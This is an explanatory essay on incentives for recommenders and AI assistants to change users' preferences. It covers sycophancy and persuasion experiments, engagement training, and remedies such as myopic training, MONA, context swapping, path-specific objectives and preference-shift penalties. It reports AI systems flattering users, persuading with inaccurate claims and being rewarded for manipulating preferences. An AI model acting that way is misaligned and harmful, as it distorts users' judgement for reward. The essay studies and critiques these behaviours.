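Measurements of that kind come from experiments in which researchers choose how the assistant behaves. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by testing 11 models on requests for personal advice. One set came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers picked 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of them on average. In the preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that they ran the tests from March to August 2025 and used a version of GPT-4o older than the April update. A fair amount of sycophancy was therefore normal before OpenAI's mistake.

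They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic one, 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own lives, like Ana's with her sister, and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. GPT-4o had a hidden instruction to treat the person's actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified.

Participants who talked to the approving assistant rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a 7-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise, put things right or change their own behaviour. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict. Of the letters that participants wrote to the other person, 50 percent contained an apology or an admission of fault when the assistant was approving, compared with 75 percent when it was critical. People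 trusted the advice less when told it came from an AI rather than a human, but it influenced them just as much.

People also preferred the assistant that took their side. In the conversations about real conflicts, they rated its replies about 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it more and said they were 13 percent more likely to use it again for similar questions. If Ana responded like the average participant, she would give a higher rating to the reply that made her less likely to call her sister.

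However, the experiments had no neutral assistant for comparison. One version approved of everything and the other disapproved of everything, so part of the gap may come from criticism that made people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues explain that a neutral condition was hard to create because readers often took neutral replies as approval. The word "dependence" in their title is also too strong, because they measured only trust and a stated intention to return after one session. To measure dependence, researchers would have to follow people for weeks or months and record how they used the assistant and whom else they asked for advice.

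### Persuasion, and how much of it lasts

Sycophancy mostly strengthens what a person already thinks. Assistants can also move people towards a view they didn't hold, and the evidence for this is stronger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with an AI system or a human persuader, then rated it again. The AI systems included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

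The AI systems were more persuasive than every group of humans. Elite debaters, including four world champions, had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours each. They shifted people's views 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did, and the AI systems shifted them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the group. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

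These effects are far larger than those of the slanted YouTube suggestions described earlier, most of which had no detectable effect on attitudes. The comparison is rough because the issues, countries and scales differ. Still, an assistant that answers a person's objections one by one has an obvious advantage in changing minds over a list of four videos.

Most of the effect of one roughly 15-minute conversation faded within months. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 percent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later. The effect might accumulate in people who consult an assistant every day, but the study didn't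 test repeated conversations.

The AI's advantage came mostly from the amount of information it supplied. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Persuasion rose with the number of checkable claims in a conversation, and accurate and inaccurate claims persuaded about equally well. Both kinds of claim were also linked equally strongly to participants' sense of having learned a lot. If users give a thumbs-up when they feel they have learned a lot, training on their ratings could reward making many confident claims, whether or not they are true, though the researchers did not test this.

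### Whether training rewards the change itself

The AI systems in these persuasion experiments influenced people because the researchers had instructed them to, and Cheng and colleagues likewise instructed their assistant to be sycophantic. Both studies show that assistants can change people, but neither trained a model on users' ratings. Cheng and colleagues think that training for immediate satisfaction has probably already made models more sycophantic. This fits OpenAI's account but is still an inference.

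Even if they are right, the training could have worked in two ways. Ana may give a thumbs-up because agreement is pleasant. In that case, a flattering reply would earn the same reward even if it left her opinion unchanged, and her growing certainty that her sister is at fault is a side effect. Or the reply may convince her that she was right, and she may rate it highly because she is now convinced. Only in the second case does the reply earn its reward by changing her opinion, which is what an instrumental control incentive requires. The published averages fit both explanations.

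The difference affects which remedies can work. If training rewards flattery for its own sake, using outside judges who mark it down would remove much of the problem. But if training rewards being convincing, a model could satisfy the same judges with replies that seem balanced and still persuade Ana. The booking model's shift from false claims to gentle discouragement is a small example of how a filter can encourage subtler influence.

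An experiment could at least show whether training on users' ratings makes assistants change users' views more. Researchers would train one copy of a model on users' ratings and another on the ratings of outsiders who read the same conversations. They would then randomly assign new users to discuss harmless topics with one of the copies, and compare their views before the conversations, after them and some months later. No study described here has run this experiment.

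### Ratings, engagement and the long term

Chatbot companies can also use feedback other than ratings. Chai Research, which runs a platform for chatbot companions, described training for engagement in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine and colleagues, 2023). An engagement reward has a longer horizon than ratings do, as in a feed. A user who comes to trust an assistant more, or who stops taking her problems to her friends, may return more often, so a lasting change in her can raise the reward. The participants who said they would return to the sycophantic assistant suggest one way this could happen.

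Williams and colleagues noted that, by 2024, the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm had occurred on some of the only platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. In one case, a man died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot on Chai's platform. They think engagement training could have contributed. A couple of cases can't establish that it did, and another widely reported death involved a platform that had not disclosed whether it trained this way.

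They also tried longer training horizons of up to ten steps. These did not significantly increase harm compared with horizons of one or two, but the training was unstable, so the result reflects their method more than the effect of long horizons. They expect manipulation to become more effective as the methods improve.

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI concluded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also promised to include sycophancy tests in its launch checks and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good. OpenAI made these commitments in spring 2025, and they don't show how it or its competitors use ratings and engagement in training today.

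Collecting ratings later would help identify replies that users like at first but are disappointed by later. If Ana loses touch with her sister and comes to regret the assistant's advice, she could express that regret in a rating after three months, but not in an immediate one. But the delay also gives the assistant more time to influence her. If she has come to believe that her sister was never worth the trouble, she may rate the same advice highly.

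## Removing the incentive from training

In the causal diagram of Ana's feed, one path runs from a recommendation directly to a click, and another runs through her interests to later clicks. A company could keep clicks as the reward but try to cut the path through her interests, so that changing them brings the system no extra reward. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, which differ in how much useful behaviour they give up and how much designers have to know about Ana.

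### Shortening the horizon

The simplest way to remove the incentive is to train the system only on the immediate reward, which makes it myopic. In the two-topic example, a myopic system gets no credit for the later clicks that topic B brings, so those clicks give it no incentive to change Ana's preferences.

A myopic system would also never learn about later benefits that don't come from changing preferences. Over an evening, the cooking series led to more minutes of viewing than the football compilation without any change in what Ana likes. A company that trains a myopic system also gives up gains in viewing like those in the *RecoMind* test, whether they came from changing people or from serving them better.

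It is also hard to be sure that a system is myopic. An outer training loop or a correlation in the data made supposedly myopic learners fail the unit tests described earlier. Even a perfectly myopic system will change a user's preferences if that increases its immediate reward.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, sort out how the horizon matters. In their definition, a system influences a person if her preferences develop differently from how they would if the system did nothing. There is an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises the reward does this. A longer horizon can affect that incentive in three ways:

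- It allows more kinds of influence, because a system can't learn a ten-step plan from five-step training.
- It can make influence worthwhile, because there is more time to recover the early loss.
- It can make influence less attractive, because the system now sees costs that arrive late.

They illustrate the second effect with Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one gives the system a reward of −100 and turns him into a conspiracy theorist. Each one it shows him after that gives a reward of 100, so the total is zero after two steps and positive after three.

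Carroll and colleagues also prove a general result about long horizons in a simplified setting. A person starts with one set of preferences, and a particular action can permanently switch her to another. Nothing happens by chance, and the reward at each step reflects her preferences at that step. If the system can get a higher long-run average reward per step by switching her than by never doing so, then every optimal policy switches her when the horizon is long enough. Any reward lost in making the switch is lost only once, while the gain from the higher average keeps adding up.

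The theorem gives a sufficient condition but doesn't specify how long "long enough" is, and it might be longer than any company's horizon. For short horizons, they give an example rather than a theorem. Clickbait gets more engagement now but makes users trust the recommendations less, so they engage less later. A system with a one-step horizon always shows clickbait, while a system with a longer horizon learns to avoid it. They note that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Lengthening the horizon can therefore remove one kind of harmful influence and introduce another.

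*MONA* (2025) offers a newer version of myopia, which adds an approval score to the immediate reward. Whoever gives the approval can consider long-term effects. An editor could approve the cooking series because it will keep Ana happily occupied all evening, and the ranker would be rewarded for the approval but not for the later minutes. *MONA* proves that such a system has no instrumental control incentive over later states or rewards, while ordinary reinforcement learning has one over all of them. The system still has this incentive over the state that immediately follows its action, and over the reward and approval that depend on that state.

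That exception matters most for assistants, because a reply can change Ana's opinion before she rates it. Asking Ana herself for the approval wouldn't help, since the reply could influence her approval too.

### Rotating the learners

Krueger and colleagues designed a remedy for the case where an outer loop reveals an incentive that myopia was meant to hide. They call it *context swapping*, and it works as follows:

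1. Make several copies of the environment and put one learner in each.
2. Let each learner observe its copy, act once and receive its reward.
3. Move every learner to the next copy, in a fixed rotation.
4. Repeat this for a set number of steps, then let the outer loop compare the learners' scores and copy the best ones.

If there are more copies of the environment than steps between the outer loop's comparisons of learners, no learner returns to a copy before the next comparison. Any benefit from changing a copy goes to the next learner that uses it.

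The prisoner's dilemma from the unit tests shows why swapping helps. Suppose one learner always cooperates and the rest always defect. Without swapping, the cooperator scores 0 per round and each defector scores −1/2, so the outer loop copies the cooperator. With swapping, the cooperator keeps entering copies of the environment where another learner has just defected, so it scores −1, while the defector that follows it scores 1/2. The cooperator now has the lowest score in the population, so the outer loop drops it.

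In both unit tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly its level under ordinary training. The exceptions occurred in small populations with frequent selection. With ten learners and a comparison after every step, learners still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. Chance may partly explain this, since a cooperator that happens to follow another cooperator scores 0, which beats the score of a defector that follows a defector.

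Swapping environments did not work well in the simulated news service. Farquhar and colleagues later ran the same simulation 100 times with different random seeds and found that swapping reduced the drift in users' interests at first but increased it in the end. Drift was lower at first because learners that change environment at every step learn more slowly. But the variety also kept them from fitting the quirks of one environment, so they eventually became more accurate. An accurate recommender repeatedly shows each type of user its favourite topics, and in this simulation people become more interested in whatever they see.

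They also point out two flaws in the method. Each learner eventually returns to a copy it has already affected, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it. The copies also become less alike as different learners act in them, which makes them poor approximations of what would have happened to the same users.

A platform can't copy Ana, but it could do something similar in its product tests by assigning her to a different ranker each day. No ranker would then get much credit for how it had changed her the day before. But the test would also miss delayed harms, such as the loss of trust caused by clickbait.

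### Paying for predicted clicks

Another approach lets the system plan ahead but rewards it for predicted clicks instead of Ana's actual clicks. Everitt and colleagues propose this, building on *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020). Designers train a separate model of the user's preferences, freeze it, and use its predictions to set the reward. Changing Ana's real interests no longer affects the reward, so the system has no instrumental control incentive over them. It still gains by recommending things that the model predicts she'll like.

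An example from the discussion of *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) shows the effect. An app lines up five posts, each linked from the one before, and a user leaves if she doesn't click. She clicks on each cat post with a probability of 50 percent. She clicks on a first panda post with a probability of only 40 percent, but if she does, she becomes so keen on pandas that she clicks on all the rest. Five panda posts therefore get an expected 2 clicks, compared with about 0.97 for five cat posts, so a system rewarded for real clicks chooses pandas. If the reward is instead calculated from a frozen model of her original interests, every panda post counts at 40 percent. The panda sequence is then worth only 0.66 clicks, and the system chooses cats.

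Whether the method works depends on what data the model is trained on. Everitt and colleagues warn that the model must predict what the original user would click, without including changes caused by earlier posts. Suppose engineers train it on a log of 100 people who were shown the first post in the panda sequence. Forty clicked on it, were shown the four later posts, and clicked on all of them, which makes 200 clicks from 260 showings. A simple model would learn that people click on 77 percent of panda posts and prefer them to cats. It would then reward the system for the change it was supposed to ignore. *Discovering Agents* (2022) makes the same point in causal terms. If the model is trained on past click data, as is common in practice, the way people react to being influenced still affects the predicted clicks.

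One solution is to train the model on how people respond to a post offered on its own. In the panda log, that means using only the first showing, which gives the correct 40 percent. But this throws away most of the data. One reply to Armstrong and Gorman adds that it is very hard to build an accurate model of one person's original opinions from her clicks alone. Pooling many users' clicks helps, but then it is harder to tell what people wanted before the feed influenced them from what they wanted afterwards.

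Even a perfect model of a user's interests would go out of date. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine a user who becomes interested in politics for reasons of her own and starts clicking on the few political posts she gets. A system using the old model would keep showing her very few. Updating the model from her recent clicks could fix this, but those clicks also reflect what the system has shown her, so updating can restore the system's incentive to change her interests. To update safely, designers would need to separate changes the feed caused from changes that would have happened anyway.

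Freezing preferences can also preserve a change that has already happened. If designers record Bob's preferences after he has become a conspiracy theorist, the policy that scores best under those preferences is to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues show that if he then lost interest by chance, the system would score higher by drawing him back in. They call this "reward lock-in".

Armstrong and Gorman raise a different problem that would remain even with an up-to-date model. In their example, a mobile game matches a newcomer with a stronger opponent who carries a flashy, expensive sword. She loses, overrates the sword and buys one. A designer can remove the incentive to distort her ranking of the items by predicting her purchases from her original ranking. But the match also teaches her about the game, and what she learns affects what she buys. If her knowledge and her ranking tend to change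 together, a system that changes her knowledge may also change her ranking. They argue that the system can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the ranking deliberately.

The researchers who proposed the method agreed that a system with no incentive to control something may still influence it as a side effect. They added "instrumental" to the name "control incentive" to make that clearer.

### Path-specific objectives

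Farquhar and colleagues turn these ideas into a general method. They divide the environment into a *delicate state*, $Z$, and a *robust state*, $S$. The delicate state covers whatever is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as a person's political views. The robust state is the rest. In a video app, it might include how much data a user has downloaded, which the company knows how to price.

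A state can be hard to reward for several reasons. Its possible values may have no ethical ranking, as with people's political opinions, or designers may be unable to describe the ranking correctly. Designers may be unable to enforce a reward because the system can tamper with it. The law may forbid them to reward a system for moving a market price. They may also want to keep roles separate, as when a judge applies the law without considering the political consequences.

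Ordinary training gives an action $a$ credit for everything that follows from it, including its effect on the delicate state. A *path-specific objective* counts only the reward that an action produces through permitted causal paths. If $\pi$ is the policy that the system expects to follow afterwards, and $\bar a$ is a default action, the two objectives are

$$\text{ordinary: } \mathbb{E}\left[U_{\pi,\,a,\,Z_a}\right], \qquad \text{path-specific: } \mathbb{E}\left[U_{\pi,\,a,\,Z_{\bar a}}\right].$$

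Here $U$ is the total reward, $Z_a$ is the delicate state as it would develop after action $a$, and $Z_{\bar a}$ is the delicate state as it would develop after the default. To score an action, the designers forecast the delicate state under the default, simulate everything else as if the system had taken the action, and add up the reward. This cuts every arrow in the diagram that runs from the action or the robust state to a later delicate state. If the designers cut only the arrows from the action, the system could still influence Ana's interests through the robust state.

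In the two-topic example, Ana's interest in B is the delicate state and topic A is the default. With that interest held at its starting value, eight showings of B score 0.8 clicks and eight showings of A score 3.2, so the system shows A.

If a friend then gets Ana interested in B, and her chance of clicking on it rises to 0.6, the system can use that value in its next decision. B now scores higher than A, so the system switches to B. A model frozen on Ana's first day would have kept showing her A. The system is still not rewarded for raising her interest, but it can respond once it has risen.

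### The ice-cream example

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1 and the short route gives 10, but a person is blocking the short one. The person's position is the delicate state, and the agent can change it by pushing the person into the river, which earns no reward itself but clears the way.

An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short way, for a total of 10. The path-specific agent scores every plan as if the person stayed and blocked the path, so barging and then taking the short way scores 0. It therefore takes the long way, which scores 1.

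A designer could also prevent this by taking off 11 points for barging, which would leave the ordinary agent with −1. That works because pushing people into rivers is obviously wrong. Specifying a penalty for each undesirable change in someone's political views is much harder.

The researchers also tested an agent that acts at random a tenth of the time. It sometimes barges by accident, and once the person is in the river, it takes the short way. Its average reward rises to 1.43, or 0.9 with an 11-point penalty for barging. The researchers regard this flexibility as an advantage because the harm is already done and the agent didn't plan it. The advantage is less clear in a feed. If the app happens to show Ana conspiracy videos while exploring and she gets interested, a path-specific objective that starts from her current interests lets it keep showing them.

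The method also applies outside recommendation. *Human Control* (2023) describes a way to train an agent to prepare for a possible shutdown instruction without trying to cause or prevent one. The agent plans for both possibilities but ignores its effect on how likely the instruction is. This is a path-specific objective that blocks the path from the agent's action to the human's instruction.

### Choosing what would have happened

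A path-specific objective needs a forecast of how the delicate state would develop by default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three baselines.

| Baseline | Assumption about the delicate state | For Ana's interests | What designers need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | It develops as it would under a trusted policy | They change as they would if the app recommended posts at random | A simulation of how posts affect her |
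| State | It follows a rule that the designers choose | Her favourite topic becomes slightly more of a favourite each week | Knowledge of how interests usually change |
| Fixed | It stays as it is | They stay as they are now | A record of her interests and reason to expect little change |

The policy baseline is the most principled, but it requires the most knowledge. The fixed baseline is the easiest, and the frozen preference model is a special case of it. With any of these baselines, the forecast must not depend, even indirectly, on the action being evaluated. Otherwise, training can again reward the system for changing Ana's interests.

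Farquhar and colleagues tried all three baselines in the simulated news service. They treated users' interests as delicate and their loyalty as robust, reasoning that a service may properly earn loyalty by being good. The recommenders still learned by predicting clicks, but the outer loop now scored each one as if users' interests had followed the baseline. The policy baseline used random recommendations, the state baseline made each user's favourite topic slightly more popular at each step, and the fixed baseline used users' original interests.

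Over the 100 simulated runs, all three reduced the drift in interests by similar amounts, with the policy baseline reducing it slightly more than the others. Accuracy was about the same as in ordinary training with the outer loop, and training took less than 15 percent longer. Loyalty changed about as much as before, as intended.

The decision to treat loyalty as robust needs more scrutiny than it received in the experiment. A real app could also build loyalty through a habit that Ana would rather not have. If the company doesn't count her habits as delicate, the objective still creates an incentive to build them.

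### When removing the incentive isn't enough

Interests drifted under every method in the simulated news service, and even a recommender that chose topics at random caused some drift.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a condition called *stability*. A delicate state is stable if side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if they fumble with it or use it as a hammer. Removing the incentive stops the system from looking for the right spots, but that isn't enough if the box falls open whenever anyone touches it.

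They suggest that political views may be fairly stable, since people already live among many competing influences. The experiments on real feeds partly support this, because most of the slanted YouTube suggestions had no detectable effect on attitudes. But switching people to X's ranked feed in 2023 shifted their views on current events, and nobody has shown that the algorithm had an incentive to do that. Stability may also differ between people. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the content that most interests a person might also be the content that would radicalise her, so a recommender could radicalise her just by serving her interests well.

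A single bad case can show that a state is unstable, so a company could look for bad cases by measuring how people change under a feed that has no incentive to change them. Finding only good cases, however many, would not prove that the state is stable.

Krueger and colleagues think that removing the incentive to change people is often better than forbidding the system from changing them at all. People change their minds because of good arguments and evidence, and a system with an incentive to preserve their preferences would have a reason to withhold both. This argument is strong where side effects are mild, but in an unstable environment like the news simulation, removing the incentive leaves much of the drift in place.

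### What an experiment can't measure

For a real user, the path-specific score is hard to calculate. Suppose a company wants to calculate the score for showing Ana topic B first. It needs to know how she would respond to later recommendations after seeing B, but with the interests she would have had after seeing A. Showing B to half its users and A to the other half, then comparing their clicks, can't directly measure this, because nobody in either half has seen B but has the interests they would have had after seeing A.

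Even a perfect experiment doesn't reveal the answer once effects extend beyond a single step. Ana's record after the first post affects her later clicks directly, which is permitted, and also affects what she becomes interested in, which isn't. The calculation requires her record as it would be after B for the permitted path and as it would be after A for the forbidden one, but she can have only one record. Farquhar and colleagues explain that designers can calculate the answer in a simulation, where they know how everything works, and that milder assumptions sometimes give upper and lower limits.

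A wrong forecast doesn't necessarily bring the incentive back. If the company's model has no path from the system's action to Ana's interests, the system can't score higher by changing them, even if a poor forecast leads it to recommend things she doesn't want. The incentive can return if the forecast uses data that the system has influenced, as with the panda log.

The designers also have to observe the delicate state at least partly, which is hard when that state is a user's beliefs, and draw a causal diagram that resembles reality. Published tests of path-specific objectives for recommenders appear to be limited to simulations, where the researchers defined the diagram themselves and could read users' interests directly. To use a policy baseline on a real feed, a company would have to predict how Ana's interests would develop under recommendations it never shows her.

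## Predicting preference shifts and penalising them

To predict how Ana's interests would develop under recommendations she never sees, a company needs a model of how recommendations change people. In the simulations described so far, researchers wrote that model by hand. In a 2022 paper on induced preference shifts, Carroll and colleagues propose learning it from logs that platforms already keep. A company could then simulate its users under a new policy before deploying it, measure how far the policy would shift their preferences, and train the policy to shift them less.

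### Inferring preferences from a log

A log records slates and choices but never preferences, so the method trains a neural network on something the log can confirm. The network takes a user's history and outputs a belief about her next preferences, which is a probability for each preference vector she might have. A choice rule, which the designers assume in advance, turns this belief into a prediction of what she will pick from the next slate, $s_{t+1}$:

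$$P(x_{t+1}\mid \text{history}, s_{t+1}) = \sum_{u} P(x_{t+1}\mid u, s_{t+1})\,P(u\mid \text{history}).$$

Suppose the network gives a 70 percent probability to Ana's old vector, (2, 1), and 30 percent to (1, 2), which puts informative videos ahead of funny ones. The next slate holds one comedy sketch and one lecture. Under the logit rule with $\beta = 1$, a user with the first vector picks the sketch 73 percent of the time and a user with the second picks it 27 percent, so the network gives Ana a 59 percent chance of picking the sketch. If she picks the lecture, training moves some probability towards the second vector for histories like hers. Over many users, the network learns which sequences of slates tend to lead to which preferences, without a hand-written rule.

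The company can then simulate a policy it has never deployed:

1. The network takes Ana's real history and produces a belief about her preferences.
2. The new policy chooses a slate.
3. The program draws a choice at random from the predicted probabilities.
4. It adds the slate and the choice to her history, and the cycle starts again.

Averaging many such runs gives a forecast of her preferences at each future step. A new policy will produce histories unlike those in the log, so the network has to extrapolate. Carroll and colleagues are hopeful that it can do this if the log comes from many different policies, which they think is likely in practice.

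A forecast that starts from a user's current preferences ignores how the old feed has already changed them. If the feed has pushed her views to an extreme, a new policy that merely keeps them there will look harmless. The method therefore adds one network that infers her initial preferences from her later choices, and another that uses them to simulate what she would want now if a different policy had chosen her feed from the first day. These estimates were somewhat less accurate than the ordinary forecasts, partly because the first network recovers only her early preferences and not the rest of her state of mind, such as what she expected the app to offer.

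### Safe shifts and the distance from them

A designer can't tell from a forecast whether a shift is bad. Carroll and colleagues choose a few courses of preference change that they trust enough to use as a baseline, and call these *safe shifts*. They treat any large departure from them as a reason to investigate, without defining good and bad shifts.

They use two baselines. In the first, the user keeps her initial preferences, which they call "very crude" because people's preferences change even without a feed. The second is meant to capture this natural change. Ideally, it would describe a user who could see and take in everything on the platform and fully control how her preferences developed. Nobody has data on such a user, so they substitute one who is shown random slates. The two baselines correspond to the fixed and policy baselines for path-specific objectives.

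The distance between the shifts that a policy $\pi$ induces and a safe shift is

$$D(u^{\pi}, u^{\text{safe}}) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\top u_t^{\pi} - x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right],$$

where $x_t$ is the item the user picks under the policy, $u_t^{\pi}$ is what she prefers by then, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is what she would have preferred along the safe course. Suppose the app has moved Ana from (2, 1) to (1, 2), and she picks a lecture. It is worth 2 to her now and would have been worth 1 to her at the start, so it adds 1 to the distance from her initial preferences. A funny explainer is worth 3 either way and adds nothing.

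The formula measures how much of Ana's enjoyment depends on her having changed, which is what matters if the worry is a system that profits from changing her. It is a poor measure of how much she changed, and it isn't a true distance because it can be negative. If Ana picks a sketch, which is now worth 1 to her instead of 2, the total falls by 1. Carroll and colleagues say that designers could easily substitute another measure.

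### Three versions of the same user

The training objective takes the engagement a policy earns and subtracts the two distances, each with its own weight. Once the terms are collected and rescaled, this becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\top u_t^{\pi} + \nu_1\, x_t^\top u_0 + \nu_2\, x_t^\top u_t^{\text{rnd}}\right],$$

summed over all steps. The first term is the value of Ana's pick to her as she is now. The second is its value to Ana as she was at the start, and the third is its value to Ana as she would be after the same time on a random feed. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set how much the second and third terms count. The experiments set both to 1, which amounts to subtracting a third of each distance from engagement. The policy then earns most from items that all three versions of Ana would value.

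Unlike a path-specific objective, this one has a first term that still rewards the system for changing Ana's preferences. The objective relies on the other two terms to outweigh that reward, so a change that increases engagement enough can still raise the total score. It also gives the system a reason to keep her preferences the same, because she will then choose more of what she initially liked. Carroll and colleagues don't want a system that tries to keep people static, and they recognise that optimising only for closeness to initial preferences would produce one. They combine the three terms to hedge between imperfect measures of value.

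In return, the penalty covers side effects, because the distance counts any shift the model can predict, even if the shift doesn't benefit the system.

### The simulated users

Checking forecasts of preferences requires knowing the true preferences, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. Preferences and items are vectors with two attributes and length one, so each is a point on a circle. An item is worth 1 to a user whose preferences are at the same angle, 0 if they are a quarter-turn away and −1 if they are on the opposite side. A slate is a mixture of item types, and users must choose an item from it.

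The users' preferences start around 130°, with a standard deviation of 20°. After each slate, they expect future slates to resemble what was most common in this one, and they drift towards preferences that such a feed would satisfy. This rule adapts a theory from economics in which people partly choose their own preferences.

Users also choose more consistently in some parts of the circle than in others. Consistency peaks at 80°, where $\beta$ is 1, and again at 270°, where $\beta$ is 4. If a user at 80° is offered one item that suits her perfectly and one that leaves her indifferent, she picks the better one 73 percent of the time. At 270° she does so 98 percent of the time, so a recommender can get more engagement from her there. The environment thus incorporates the claim by Stuart Russell, a co-author of the paper, that predictable users are more profitable.

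The log contains 10,000 trajectories of 10 steps each. The network was trained on 7,500 of them and tested on the rest. On the test trajectories, it predicted users' next preferences about as well as an exact calculation using the full rules for how the users change.

Carroll and his co-authors then trained recommenders with a discount factor of 0 (myopic) and 0.99 (long-horizon), with and without the penalty. At first they trained and scored them with full knowledge of the simulated users. The table gives the total value of the items users picked, averaged over 1,000 trajectories.

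| Value of the picks according to | Myopic, no penalty | Long-horizon, no penalty | Myopic, with penalty | Long-horizon, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon policy gets 31 percent more engagement than the myopic one by driving users away from their initial preferences and gathering them in one region of the circle. Judged by those initial preferences, the items these users pick are worth nothing to them. The myopic policy moves users in the same direction, but much less. With the penalty, the long-horizon policy keeps users closer to both baselines and has by far the highest sum.

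The penalty reduces engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, a drop of 30 percent that leaves the penalised policy below even the plain myopic one. Carroll and colleagues describe this drop as slight, but many of the live tests described earlier were decided by differences of a fraction of a percent. A company could choose smaller weights and lose less engagement, but the paper reports no results for other weights.

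Oddly, the last column also shows that users of the penalised policy would have valued their picks more with their initial preferences (6.21) than they did with the preferences they had by then (5.28). The distance from their initial preferences is therefore negative, and the training rewards this. In Ana's app, the equivalent would be a feed that keeps showing comedy to someone who has started to lose interest in it.

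### When the company has only its own model

No company knows exactly how its users change, so Carroll and colleagues trained the long-horizon policies again on users simulated by the learned network. The penalised policy reached a sum of 15.52 on the true simulated users, almost as high as before. The unpenalised policy trained in the same way reached only 3.36. In this environment, the penalty works even when it relies on an imperfect model of users.

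A company would also have to use the learned model to score its policies, and the model's errors are more worrying there. The unpenalised policy trained on the true users had a real distance of 8.6 from the random-feed baseline, but the learned model estimated it at 3.5. The model still ranked both penalised policies above both unpenalised ones, as Carroll and colleagues rightly stress. But a company that approved every policy below some fixed distance could still approve a harmful one, because the model can underestimate large shifts.

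The model also ranked the two penalised policies in the wrong order, scoring the one trained on its own simulated users at 15.15 and the one that was actually better at 14.87. The difference is small, but it suggests how a policy can adapt to the errors of the model used to train it.

### What the scores can and can't establish

The penalised policy was trained to maximise the same sum used to score it, so its winning score of 16.05 shows that the training worked, not that users were better off. Carroll and colleagues argue that the sum is a better stand-in for value than any of its parts, which is plausible, but the experiment assumes this and doesn't test it. The comparison between the two unpenalised policies is better evidence because neither was trained on the sum, and the sum still correctly identified the policy that had shifted users' preferences more.

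Carroll and colleagues also designed the environment to favour manipulation, and they note that real settings may not share this property. The choice is reasonable for testing a remedy, since a penalty on manipulation has no effect where manipulation isn't rewarded. But it means the experiment can't show how often real feeds have the problem.

The assumed choice rule creates a deeper difficulty. In the logit formula, $\beta$ and the preference vector appear only as a product, so a user with the vector (2, 1) and $\beta = 1$ makes the same choices as one with (1, 0.5) and $\beta = 2$. Every item is worth twice as much to the first user, but a designer can't distinguish the two from their logged choices. The simulation avoids this by fixing the length of every vector at one, which a designer can't do to real people. This ambiguity is an instance of the general problem that Armstrong and Mindermann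 identified.

Carroll and colleagues reply that some assumption of this kind is almost unavoidable, and that earlier work assumed far more by specifying the whole process by which preferences change. They also tested a choice rule with the wrong values of $\beta$. The forecasts held up under a moderate error and got worse under a larger one. A worse rule also predicted choices less well, so a company, which can observe choices, could use the prediction errors to improve the rule. But this wouldn't help it decide between two rules that predict the same choices but differ on what those choices are worth.

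### Is a random feed natural?

People who don't use a recommender search, follow friends' suggestions and go back to what they liked, rather than seeing random content. A random slate removes the recommender's influence but also most of the user's control, although the ideal behind the baseline was a user with full control. The slate also depends on what the platform holds. If half the videos on Ana's app are pranks, about half of her random slate will be pranks, and their effect on her preferences will count as "natural" development.

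Random feeds can shift people's preferences a long way too, as in the model by Hązła and colleagues. In Carroll's simulation, users on the random feed drifted from 130° towards the region around 80°, where users choose more consistently than their neighbours on the circle. A random feed can also carry more harmful material than a selective one. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) compares policies that balance clicks against harm while preferences change. In its results for the action genre, a uniform policy had a 16 percent probability of harm and got clicks 49 percent of the time, while the best policy had a 5.5 percent probability of harm and got clicks 81 percent.

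Ashton and Franklin think that penalising the wrong kind of shift is promising, but that the random feed is the wrong way to identify it. Their main objection is that people welcome some of the changes a recommender causes. If the app introduces Ana to pottery and she is glad of it, the app is still penalised for her new interest, because she wouldn't have cared for the videos before using the app or after using a random feed. Carroll and colleagues accept that any list of safe shifts will be incomplete, so some harmless policies will be penalised. They present this as deliberate caution. Whether that caution is justified depends on which changes are legitimate, and we can't determine that by measuring distance from a baseline.

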